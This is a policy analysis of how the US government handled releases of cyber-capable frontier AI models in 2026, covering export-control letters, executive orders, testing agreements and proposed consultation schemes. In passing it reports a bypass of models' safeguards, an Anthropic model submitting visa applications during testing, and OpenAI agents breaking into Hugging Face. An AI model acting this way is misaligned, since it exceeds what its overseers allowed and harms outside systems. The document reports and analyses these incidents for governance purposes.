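In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published its questions in February 2024 and allowed 30 days for answers. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 300 comments, which NTIA made public. In its report that July, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, and to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew.

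The Bureau published a draft rule in 2015, so anyone can compare it with the later rule and see which objections succeeded. The NTIA published questions instead of a draft rule, so it is hard to say what the comments it received changed. They clearly informed its report, which discusses them at length, but the agency might have reached the same conclusion without them. The report created no legal duties, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

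The consultation took about five months from questions to report. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber time horizons had been doubling in about the same time. A five-month process is acceptable for advice about a whole class of models but much too slow for a decision about a single model.

### Could any of this work in three weeks?

A company that plans to release a cyber-capable model in three weeks couldn't wait for the 61-day comment period of 2015, or even for the NTIA's 30 days. The first two stages of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would fit, since they take up to 12 business days. They are that short partly because the process leaves out everyone outside government.

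Consultation took up only a small part of the eight years needed to correct the intrusion software rules. Commenters identified the main faults within two months. Members of the arrangement then took more than two years to agree on the changes, and the US government took almost four more to write its rule. A company that controls its own release date could act on an objection the same day.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. In 2015 the commenters had the full draft and could compare it with their own work. In 2021 the Bureau let commenters submit confidential business information if they also supplied a public version, which protects the secrets that commenters give to the government. But before a model's release, the developer or a government tester holds most of the secrets, and the people affected would need some of them to judge whether the model is safe enough.

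Still, much of what the commenters contributed in 2015 required no secret evidence. A software maintainer can say that its project already has forty unrepaired flaws and two people to fix them without seeing a model's test results. A hospital can say how long it needs to install an update, but neither could check a developer's claim that its safeguards work.

The Bureau also used a faster method in 2022, when it asked industry members of its standing Technical Advisory Committees to help with guidance during the delay. A standing committee could respond within weeks because the government has already chosen its members and could vet them in advance to see sensitive material. But it would leave out small software projects that nobody had thought to include, as Anthropic's first invitation list did.

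## What has the US government done when such a model was about to be released?

Between April and December 2026, the US government took several steps without a new law from Congress. The most forceful was a private letter in June, which the Commerce Department used to stop two AI models without a comment period. When the department planned to control intrusion software in 2015, it published a draft and received almost 300 comments. The other steps in 2026 were mostly requests and voluntary agreements, though companies had reason to treat some of the requests as orders.

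### Talks and testing agreements in the spring

No US law required Anthropic to consult the government before it gave Mythos Preview to its chosen partners in April. The company briefed senior officials anyway, Hadas Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. According to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the largest banks to discuss the model. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model.

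That spring, the White House reportedly objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. An informal objection like this produces no decision that outsiders can read or the company can appeal. Anthropic did expand Project Glasswing in June, after discussions that included the government.

On 5 May the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before launch and keep studying them afterwards. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Hadas Gold that it had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it was testing. As announced, the agreements cover testing and research but don't make a launch depend on the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also submit models to CAISI, and by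 early July the government was pressing Meta to join them.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House was already considering a more formal review. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, that draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other selected organisations received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

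The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day testing as mandatory. BGR describes it as voluntary, like the shorter window in the signed order. BGR's comparison is more detailed, so the draft was probably less strict than The Next Web reported. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two texts were otherwise substantially the same. He added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

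### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers model releases. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a way to measure models' cyber abilities and a framework for working with developers.

The Director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but does not have to consult anyone outside the government. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

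The framework is voluntary. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

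Under the order, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. Many news reports wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and a report in The Next Web. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March and allowed the full 30 days, the trusted partners would get it on 31 March. If they then had 30 days of their own, the public would get it on 30 April, 60 days after the government did. The order doesn't say how long the partners should have the model before public release, and a developer could give the government three days instead of 30.

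The difference matters to defenders because, under the actual text, a utility chosen as a trusted partner would normally wait for officials to finish their tests before repairing its systems, whereas on the mistaken reading it might make those repairs during the tests.

Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, because section 5 preserves departments' existing legal authority. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model couldn't sue on the basis of the order.

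### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards.

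The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including American customers. It said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice. This explanation is plausible, because a company often doesn't know its users' nationality, and a customer's staff may come from many countries.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. If so, Anthropic could fairly complain about being singled out, but a common weakness can still be dangerous. The government cited national security and an unacceptable risk that the models would serve foreign military intelligence. The government did not publish the letter or the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders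 could not judge how serious the problem was. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

The secrecy also encouraged speculation. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to fix, and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment.

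On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, in place, so Mythos 5 came back first, but only for selected users.

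Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to conditions he had negotiated with Anthropic. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the first letter.

### Was access to Fable an export?

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, using an "is-informed" letter. It has often done this for shipments of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Lawyers have found problems with all three things the department needed to use the same power against Fable and Mythos: a controlled item, an event that counts as an export, and a legal ground for demanding a licence.

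Commerce treated the models themselves, as distinct from their weights or source code, as controlled technology, which it had never done before. The law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown objects that Commerce didn't identify any such item in its letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. That exemption might have applied to Fable, which was on public sale, but it fits Mythos less well.

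The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different route, which treats the model's output as the controlled technology. If an answer contained information needed to build a controlled item, sending that answer to a foreign user could be an export. But Commerce named the models in its letter, not their answers, and didn't specify any controlled items the answers would help someone build.

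Commerce's hardest problem is showing that an export takes place. When someone in Paris uses Fable, they send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's machines. Commerce's export-control office said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Those opinions are still on its website, and companies have relied on them. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the office regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the office doesn't have that power yet.

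Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. An ordinary Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers (a process called distillation). Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled version of a program, which is the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it. It is hard to see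 why the possibility of extraction should make access to a chatbot a deemed export when it doesn't do so for ordinary software.

Commerce's argument is much stronger when applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Yet the second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction while leaving the public without Fable. This suggests that the government mainly wanted to control who could use the models, and used export law because it was the tool available.

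Commerce gave two grounds for demanding a licence. One was a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support for concern about such users, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreign person worldwide. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This section suits a worldwide restriction better, but it doesn't establish that using a model over the internet is an export.

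The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under sanctions law, but that law protects "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. Commerce could instead add models to its public list of controlled items. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category on that list, which would at least let every developer know which technical abilities worry the government.

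Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and restricted informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the main legal question would stay open, and Commerce could make the same claim about the next model.

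### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, in response to a government request instead of an export order. On 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI said the administration had asked for the restriction. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

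That phrase may mean only that OpenAI gave officials a list of names. The headline of AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) is a stronger claim. "Approved" is accurate for Anthropic, because the company had needed an exemption from a licence requirement and said the government had approved the release. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that officials approved each of its customers, although OpenAI had just seen its rival's models become unavailable and would probably have listened if officials had objected to a customer.

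OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that cooperating on new capabilities fitted the company's strategy, but that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

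Between those releases, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the government was taking over choosing early users. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future releases, and that Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the government gives approvals and said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

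### The unpublished framework of August

Officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing the framework required by the June order. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had still not seen the details when the White House called a meeting for 4 August. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

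Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they could not scan or photograph the document, so even they relied largely on memory. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found that uninvited companies knew nothing about its contents. Allied governments also did not know who would get early access.

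The June order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. A White House official, asked about this, told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some of its contents have come out through anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports the following:

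- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition.
- Developers should submit models that are close to ready for launch, not early versions.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
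- Open-weight models appear to be left out.

The limit on employees' access could reduce the risks of internal use. But it would apply only during a review the developer had agreed to, and the dangerous internal tests may be over by the time a model is nearly ready for launch.

Leaving out open-weight models is a bigger gap, because a developer can't withdraw them after release. Some developers of open models also dislike the omission, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. In September, sources told Axios that they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review a model, or which models were covered. One described the definition of covered models as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

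Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, described the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret. The Next Web similarly argued that secret thresholds and a government preview together amount to a gate that companies can't publicly challenge.

A Semafor columnist defended some of the secrecy. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the government has few real safety standards to hide. In his view, the review's practical use is that officials learn early which abilities are coming, and they would want to keep those private if they were useful for attack or defence. This is a good reason to hide test results and perhaps the threshold, but not which office a developer should contact, how long officials have to answer,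 or whether a developer can dispute the answer.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through strong internal controls, create internal teams for the purpose and an independent committee to oversee them, and work with independent outside auditors. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models, was not among the six.

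On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Ashley Gold, 2026), the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections.

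*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risks, including cybersecurity. It discussed no new laws or rules, but one of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report problems.

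On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for some of their promises (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

| Date | What each company is due to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
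| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the Accord as nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for the internal standards that the auditors would presumably check.

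These commitments mostly address a model that misbehaves by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. They do much less about customers who direct a model to attack someone. A company could meet all four deadlines and still give a cyber-capable model to anyone it chose.

### Does a release now need government approval?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They made the remark in passing and without citing evidence, but other reporting supports part of it.

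The best evidence of government licensing comes from June. Anthropic could not restore Mythos 5 to any partner until Lutnick exempted that partner, which was licensing in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government also still helps approve applications for Anthropic's Specialized tier through a joint review.

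But much of what CNBC reported has not visibly happened. Anthropic's programme page mentions joint review only for that one tier, and OpenAI doesn't mention government approval when it describes its own decisions about who gets restricted access. Officials saw Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, but that doesn't mean they approved it. The framework also doesn't appear to cover open-weight models.

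"Approval before release" therefore describes some access to the strongest closed models fairly well, but it overstates the government's role in public launches. A developer can legally launch a new model without asking the government. But if officials object, Commerce has already shown that it can take a model off the market overnight, under a legal theory that may take months to test in court. Because of that risk, most companies with a billion-dollar product will probably ask before launching.

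For a developer, this arrangement can be harder to deal with than a licensing law. A well-written licensing law would state who decides, what they consider, how long they may take, and how an applicant can challenge a refusal. The practice in 2026 provided little of that.

| Step | Who had a say beforehand | What the government published | What an unhappy party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | The companies that signed | An announcement | Decline to sign |
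| Executive Order 14409, June | Industry officials, who argued over the length of review | The full text | Decline to take part, but not sue on the basis of the order |
| Export-control letter, June | A US company that reported the problem | Neither the letter nor the evidence | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |
| Staged launch of GPT-5.6, June–July | OpenAI | No stated criteria for choosing partners | Nothing formal that OpenAI or the government described |
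| Framework, August | Three developers, then a larger group of invited companies | Confirmation that it existed | Decline to take part; no known appeal |
| Accord and deadlines, September–December | The six companies that signed | The deadlines | Miss a deadline without a penalty |

Those with a say were nearly all officials or AI developers. The banks that met Bessent and Powell in the spring were an exception, but they were discussing a model that Anthropic had already released to its partners. These accounts include no case of software maintainers or hospitals being consulted before a launch. Under the June order, however, CISA should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools and, where appropriate, the models themselves.

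## Which consultation procedures have been proposed?

When it made release decisions in 2026, the US government listened mostly to AI developers. Seven published plans would involve other people or make the government's own role more regular. Some would let outsiders help write general rules on access, while others would warn defenders about a particular model or have officials test it. A consultation differs from a briefing because it includes a duty to answer objections in writing, and none of the seven plans has that duty among its main steps.

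### Settling the access rules in public

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal called Responsible Advanced Access. The proposal accepts that some defenders should get a model before the public does, but opposes letting the developer alone choose those defenders. It calls for a public debate to settle the rules for early access, much as researchers, software makers and governments gradually agreed on rules for vulnerability disclosure.

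Their best argument is that a private invitation list may miss whole industries, because power grids, phone networks and factories run different software and no single company knows all of it. A firm that isn't invited can't tell whether the developer considered it risky or never thought of it, and an invited competitor gains a commercial advantage.

Under one proposal, an existing public-private body would convene the discussions. The candidates include a telecommunications security committee that advises the president, the councils that represent critical industries, and meetings led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants would decide who is eligible for access, what recipients must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates the process and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules. Organisations would then apply for access under published criteria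 and share what they learned with others in their industry.

The proposal sets no deadline for the debate and names nobody to settle disagreements among the participants. It also avoids new licensing, so a developer could presumably ignore the result. All four authors work for Comcast, whose network would be a natural candidate for early access. Other industries could make the same argument about gaps, and network operators shouldn't write the eligibility rules alone.

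BSA, the software trade association, makes a similar proposal in *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, but doesn't include a public debate. Government and industry would create one voluntary process for phased releases, with fixed roles and criteria that are consistent across countries. The most capable and influential defenders would get access first. In September BSA added that security platforms should spread the benefits more widely. BSA doesn't say who would choose the first defenders or how long they would have. Large software companies could expect to be among the first to get access.

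American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* has even less detail. The think tank expects working groups from several sectors to consider who should control such models and what oversight they need, as a step towards a federal framework, but it doesn't specify members, documents or a timetable. The groups would also need to consider a criticism reported in the paper, that Project Glasswing protected a few US companies and left systems elsewhere exposed.

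### Warning the people who can respond

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a more complete procedure nearly two years before Mythos. Anyone who discovers a dangerous ability in a model, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would sort reports by urgency and send the serious ones to a working group of agencies, companies and civil society groups. CISA would lead the group for cyber threats.

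In the paper's example, a developer notices partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the tests and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in several industries, and the affected organisations patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. IAPS wrote this scenario to show its plan working. The one-year gap now looks too long, since AISI estimates that open-weight models follow within four to seven months.

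Reporting during training would give defenders more time than a review just before launch. Reports would cover test results, planned safeguards and the computing power used, but not the model's architecture, training data or training methods, which competitors and spies would want. IAPS estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. IAPS wants Congress to make reporting mandatory. However, the coordinator couldn't stop a model's release, and working group members would have no formal say in its release date.

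A year later, IAPS proposed a scheme called differential access in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which leaves the choice of users to the developer. The developer assesses the model, sets a defensive goal and selects defenders who could serve it. It then chooses one of three levels of access:

- "Promote Access" encourages wide use of lower-risk abilities.
- "Manage Access" gives vetted defenders controlled use of riskier ones.
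- "Deny by Default" limits the most dangerous abilities to very few users.

The developer then works out how to run the programme and what technical controls it needs.

Developers would judge defenders by how safely they can use a model and how much other people depend on them. These criteria can conflict, as when a rural hospital is essential to its patients but unable to run a hacking model safely. For such cases, IAPS suggests that a government or other operator could keep the model and use it to test other organisations' defences for them. In IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Covino and Ee ask the government to help with standard tests, grants and training, but not to take over choosing the defenders.

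### Having the government test first

Ball and Frazier propose two or three weeks of voluntary CAISI testing. If the testing revealed a serious danger, CISA could use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for help, such as checking networks for weaknesses or searching them for intruders. But its director would first have to find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently".

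Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, and they make a good case that the harm could be significant. It is less clear whether releasing a model that makes thousands of unknown attacks easier counts as a "specific" incident. If CISA's lawyers read the law narrowly, local governments and small businesses might get a warning but no money.

Developers would take part to avoid worse alternatives, such as a mandatory review or blame for an attack they could have helped prevent. Ball and Frazier give the example of a company that releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election and then has to answer claims that someone used it to change the result.

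In a letter to President Trump on 11 May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a stronger incentive, under which large developers would be eligible for federal contracts only if they completed a government evaluation and received approval for release. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would develop the tests with advice from independent researchers and experts from leading AI companies. The letter doesn't specify who would give approval or how long the review could take. In August, the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for binding federal standards, which the government would develop collaboratively from the best industry practice.

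A contract condition affects only companies that want the contracts. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to drop its limits on military use, according to the American Action Forum. Anthropic went to court to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk. At least one large developer was therefore willing to risk federal business over a principle, and a Chinese company without US government customers would have no such business to lose.

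Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to require reports on cyber risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. Ball and Frazier doubt that the government can use this law to force companies to hand over models. Requiring reports is a smaller demand, and is closer to the industry surveys that officials have normally used this power to conduct. But IAPS warned in 2024 that even a permanent reporting duty might not be legally secure. The contract condition avoids most of this legal uncertainty, because the government usually has wide discretion over what it buys.

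### Who would take part, and with what power?

| Plan | Who starts | Who is heard | What they see | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible advanced access | A convening body, not yet chosen | Interested parties across cybersecurity | Draft access rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Defenders first | Government and industry | Government, industry and security experts | The model, for trusted defenders | Not stated | Not stated |
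| Working groups | Not stated | Several sectors | Not stated | Not stated | Congress, on any federal framework |
| Coordinated disclosure | Whoever finds the ability | Agencies and selected outside defenders | Test results and planned safeguards | Reporting deadlines to be set | Developer on release, agencies on the response |
| Differential access | Developer | Defenders, if the developer asks them | The model, or the results of using it | Up to the developer | Developer |
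| Voluntary vetting | Developer | CAISI, then CISA | The model, then the findings | Two or three weeks | Developer |
| Contract condition | Government | Officials, company experts and independent researchers | The model and test results | Not stated | Government on contracts |

The next table compares how the plans deal with five practical problems.

| Plan | Secrecy | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Maintainers and small operators | Competition law |
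|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible advanced access | Rules public, flaws private | No deadline | Public criteria | Calls for funding, with no amount | No provision |
| Defenders first | No provision | No deadline | Fixed criteria | Benefit through security platforms | No provision |
| Working groups | No provision | No deadline | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Coordinated disclosure | Limits on what reports contain | Reports can come during training | Impartial coordinator | Agencies act on their behalf | Limited exemption |
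| Differential access | Vetting and monitoring | Developer sets the pace | Developer chooses | Testing as a service | Each developer can act alone |
| Voluntary vetting | CISA protects findings | Two or three weeks | Government tester | CISA fund | Each developer deals with officials alone |
| Contract condition | Trade secrets and dangerous details stay private | No deadline | Officials in a dispute step aside | No provision | Each developer deals with officials alone |

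### Would consultation leak dangerous information?

Each additional participant in a consultation makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 participants and about 63% with 100. Showing every affected hospital a working exploit would therefore be reckless.

Restricting access doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised people were using Mythos on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced it.

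IAPS would limit what goes into a report, exempt trade secrets from public records requests and let working groups meet in private. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes similar precautions that specialists discussed, such as role-based permissions and controlled places for testing. These measures are sensible because participants need different information. For example, a maintainer needs details of the flaw, while a hospital mainly needs to know which equipment is at risk and when.

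There can also be too much secrecy. In June, a member of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI has since helped publish an assessment of Kimi K3, so any such instruction didn't cover every model. But a similar restriction on US models would undermine the public catalogue of findings that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants and the public tests that Ball and Frazier rely on.

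### Would it take too long?

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting but concedes that AI companies release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A delay can also weaken security. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after 120 to 210 days, a 30-day consultation takes up 14% to 25% of the defenders' head start. Maintainers can use that time to repair flaws unless they have to wait for a committee first.

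Aspen Digital replies that coordination made vulnerability disclosure faster, because researchers and companies stopped fighting over each report. This is plausible, but Aspen Digital gives no measurements, and the disclosure rules took many years to develop. Agreeing on the rules before a release would avoid repeating the debate for each model.

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) make a different argument for a regular procedure. In a letter of 3 August, they warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could suspend American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The price may have doubled for other reasons, but the basic point is convincing, because a company can plan for a fixed 30-day wait much more easily than for a sudden order of unknown length.

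The senators asked the administration to explain what notice a developer gets, how it can submit technical evidence, how soon officials must decide and how the developer can appeal. These procedures would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they wouldn't give software maintainers a hearing.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends a compromise in which the government has 30 days to review a model before release and a wider group takes part after release. This would limit delay and leaks. But a maintainer who can object only after release can no longer finish repairs before the model is out.

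### Would large companies capture it?

The export-control order against Anthropic in June shows how competitors can influence a decision about a release. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials led to the order. Amazon develops its own AI models, and its cloud business was a partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon's warning may have been correct and sincere, but a company with so many interests in the outcome should supply evidence and let others judge it.

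As a partial solution, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests in its letter that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. That would have excluded Department of War officials in the Anthropic case, but it doesn't cover experts who work for competing developers. Officials can also have too much control. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the June executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

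Large companies can also dominate a consultation simply by taking part, because they have lawyers and policy staff to read every draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups argued in September that the unpublished federal framework could "enable regulatory capture" because only the largest AI companies had seen it. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, which rarely agree on regulation.

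Excluding outsiders doesn't solve this problem. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes how selective access already lets AI companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Public criteria and written reasons would at least let an excluded organisation show that a company had applied its rules inconsistently.

### Who has time to take part?

Suppose a volunteer needs 20 hours to read the documents and respond to one consultation. Six relevant releases a year would then take 120 hours, or three working weeks. A large company can pay someone to do this, but the volunteer would have to spend less time on repairs.

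Volunteer maintainers are already short of time and could easily leave an invitation to comment unanswered. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-written reports, but that since spring 2026 they have received a very large number of genuine ones.

Paying people to do the repairs may help even more than paying them to take part in consultations. The Linux Foundation has launched Akrites, an initiative that coordinates repairs on maintainers' terms and takes over critical packages that nobody maintains. The Atlantic Council reports that seven technology companies gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers deal with security reports. It also wants the public to have data on the security experiments AI companies run on open-source projects, so that maintainers would know what to expect without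 attending a meeting.

A water utility with one computer technician can't join a working group, so small operators like it need a representative, such as their trade association. The BSA plan is weaker for these operators because it prioritizes the most capable defenders and relies on security products to protect the rest. A utility with old equipment may not be able to install those products.

### Can rivals legally coordinate?

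Competition law forbids some agreements between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. If three AI developers agreed on a shared release date or a list of customers to refuse, they could look like a cartel even if they meant to protect the public.

IAPS found that uncertainty about antitrust law discouraged companies from sharing test results. It cites a 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually raise competition concerns. Information about an unreleased model is more sensitive, because competitors can learn from it how strong the next product will be. IAPS therefore suggests a limited legal exemption for sharing certain kinds of safety information.

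Ball and Frazier mention that Title VII of the Defense Production Act also lets the government set up voluntary arrangements among companies that might otherwise break competition law, though they don't propose using it. It is simpler for each developer to report to the government separately. Developers then have less need to talk to one another, and officials can pass on a warning without revealing a rival's launch plans.

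### Which plans have been tried?

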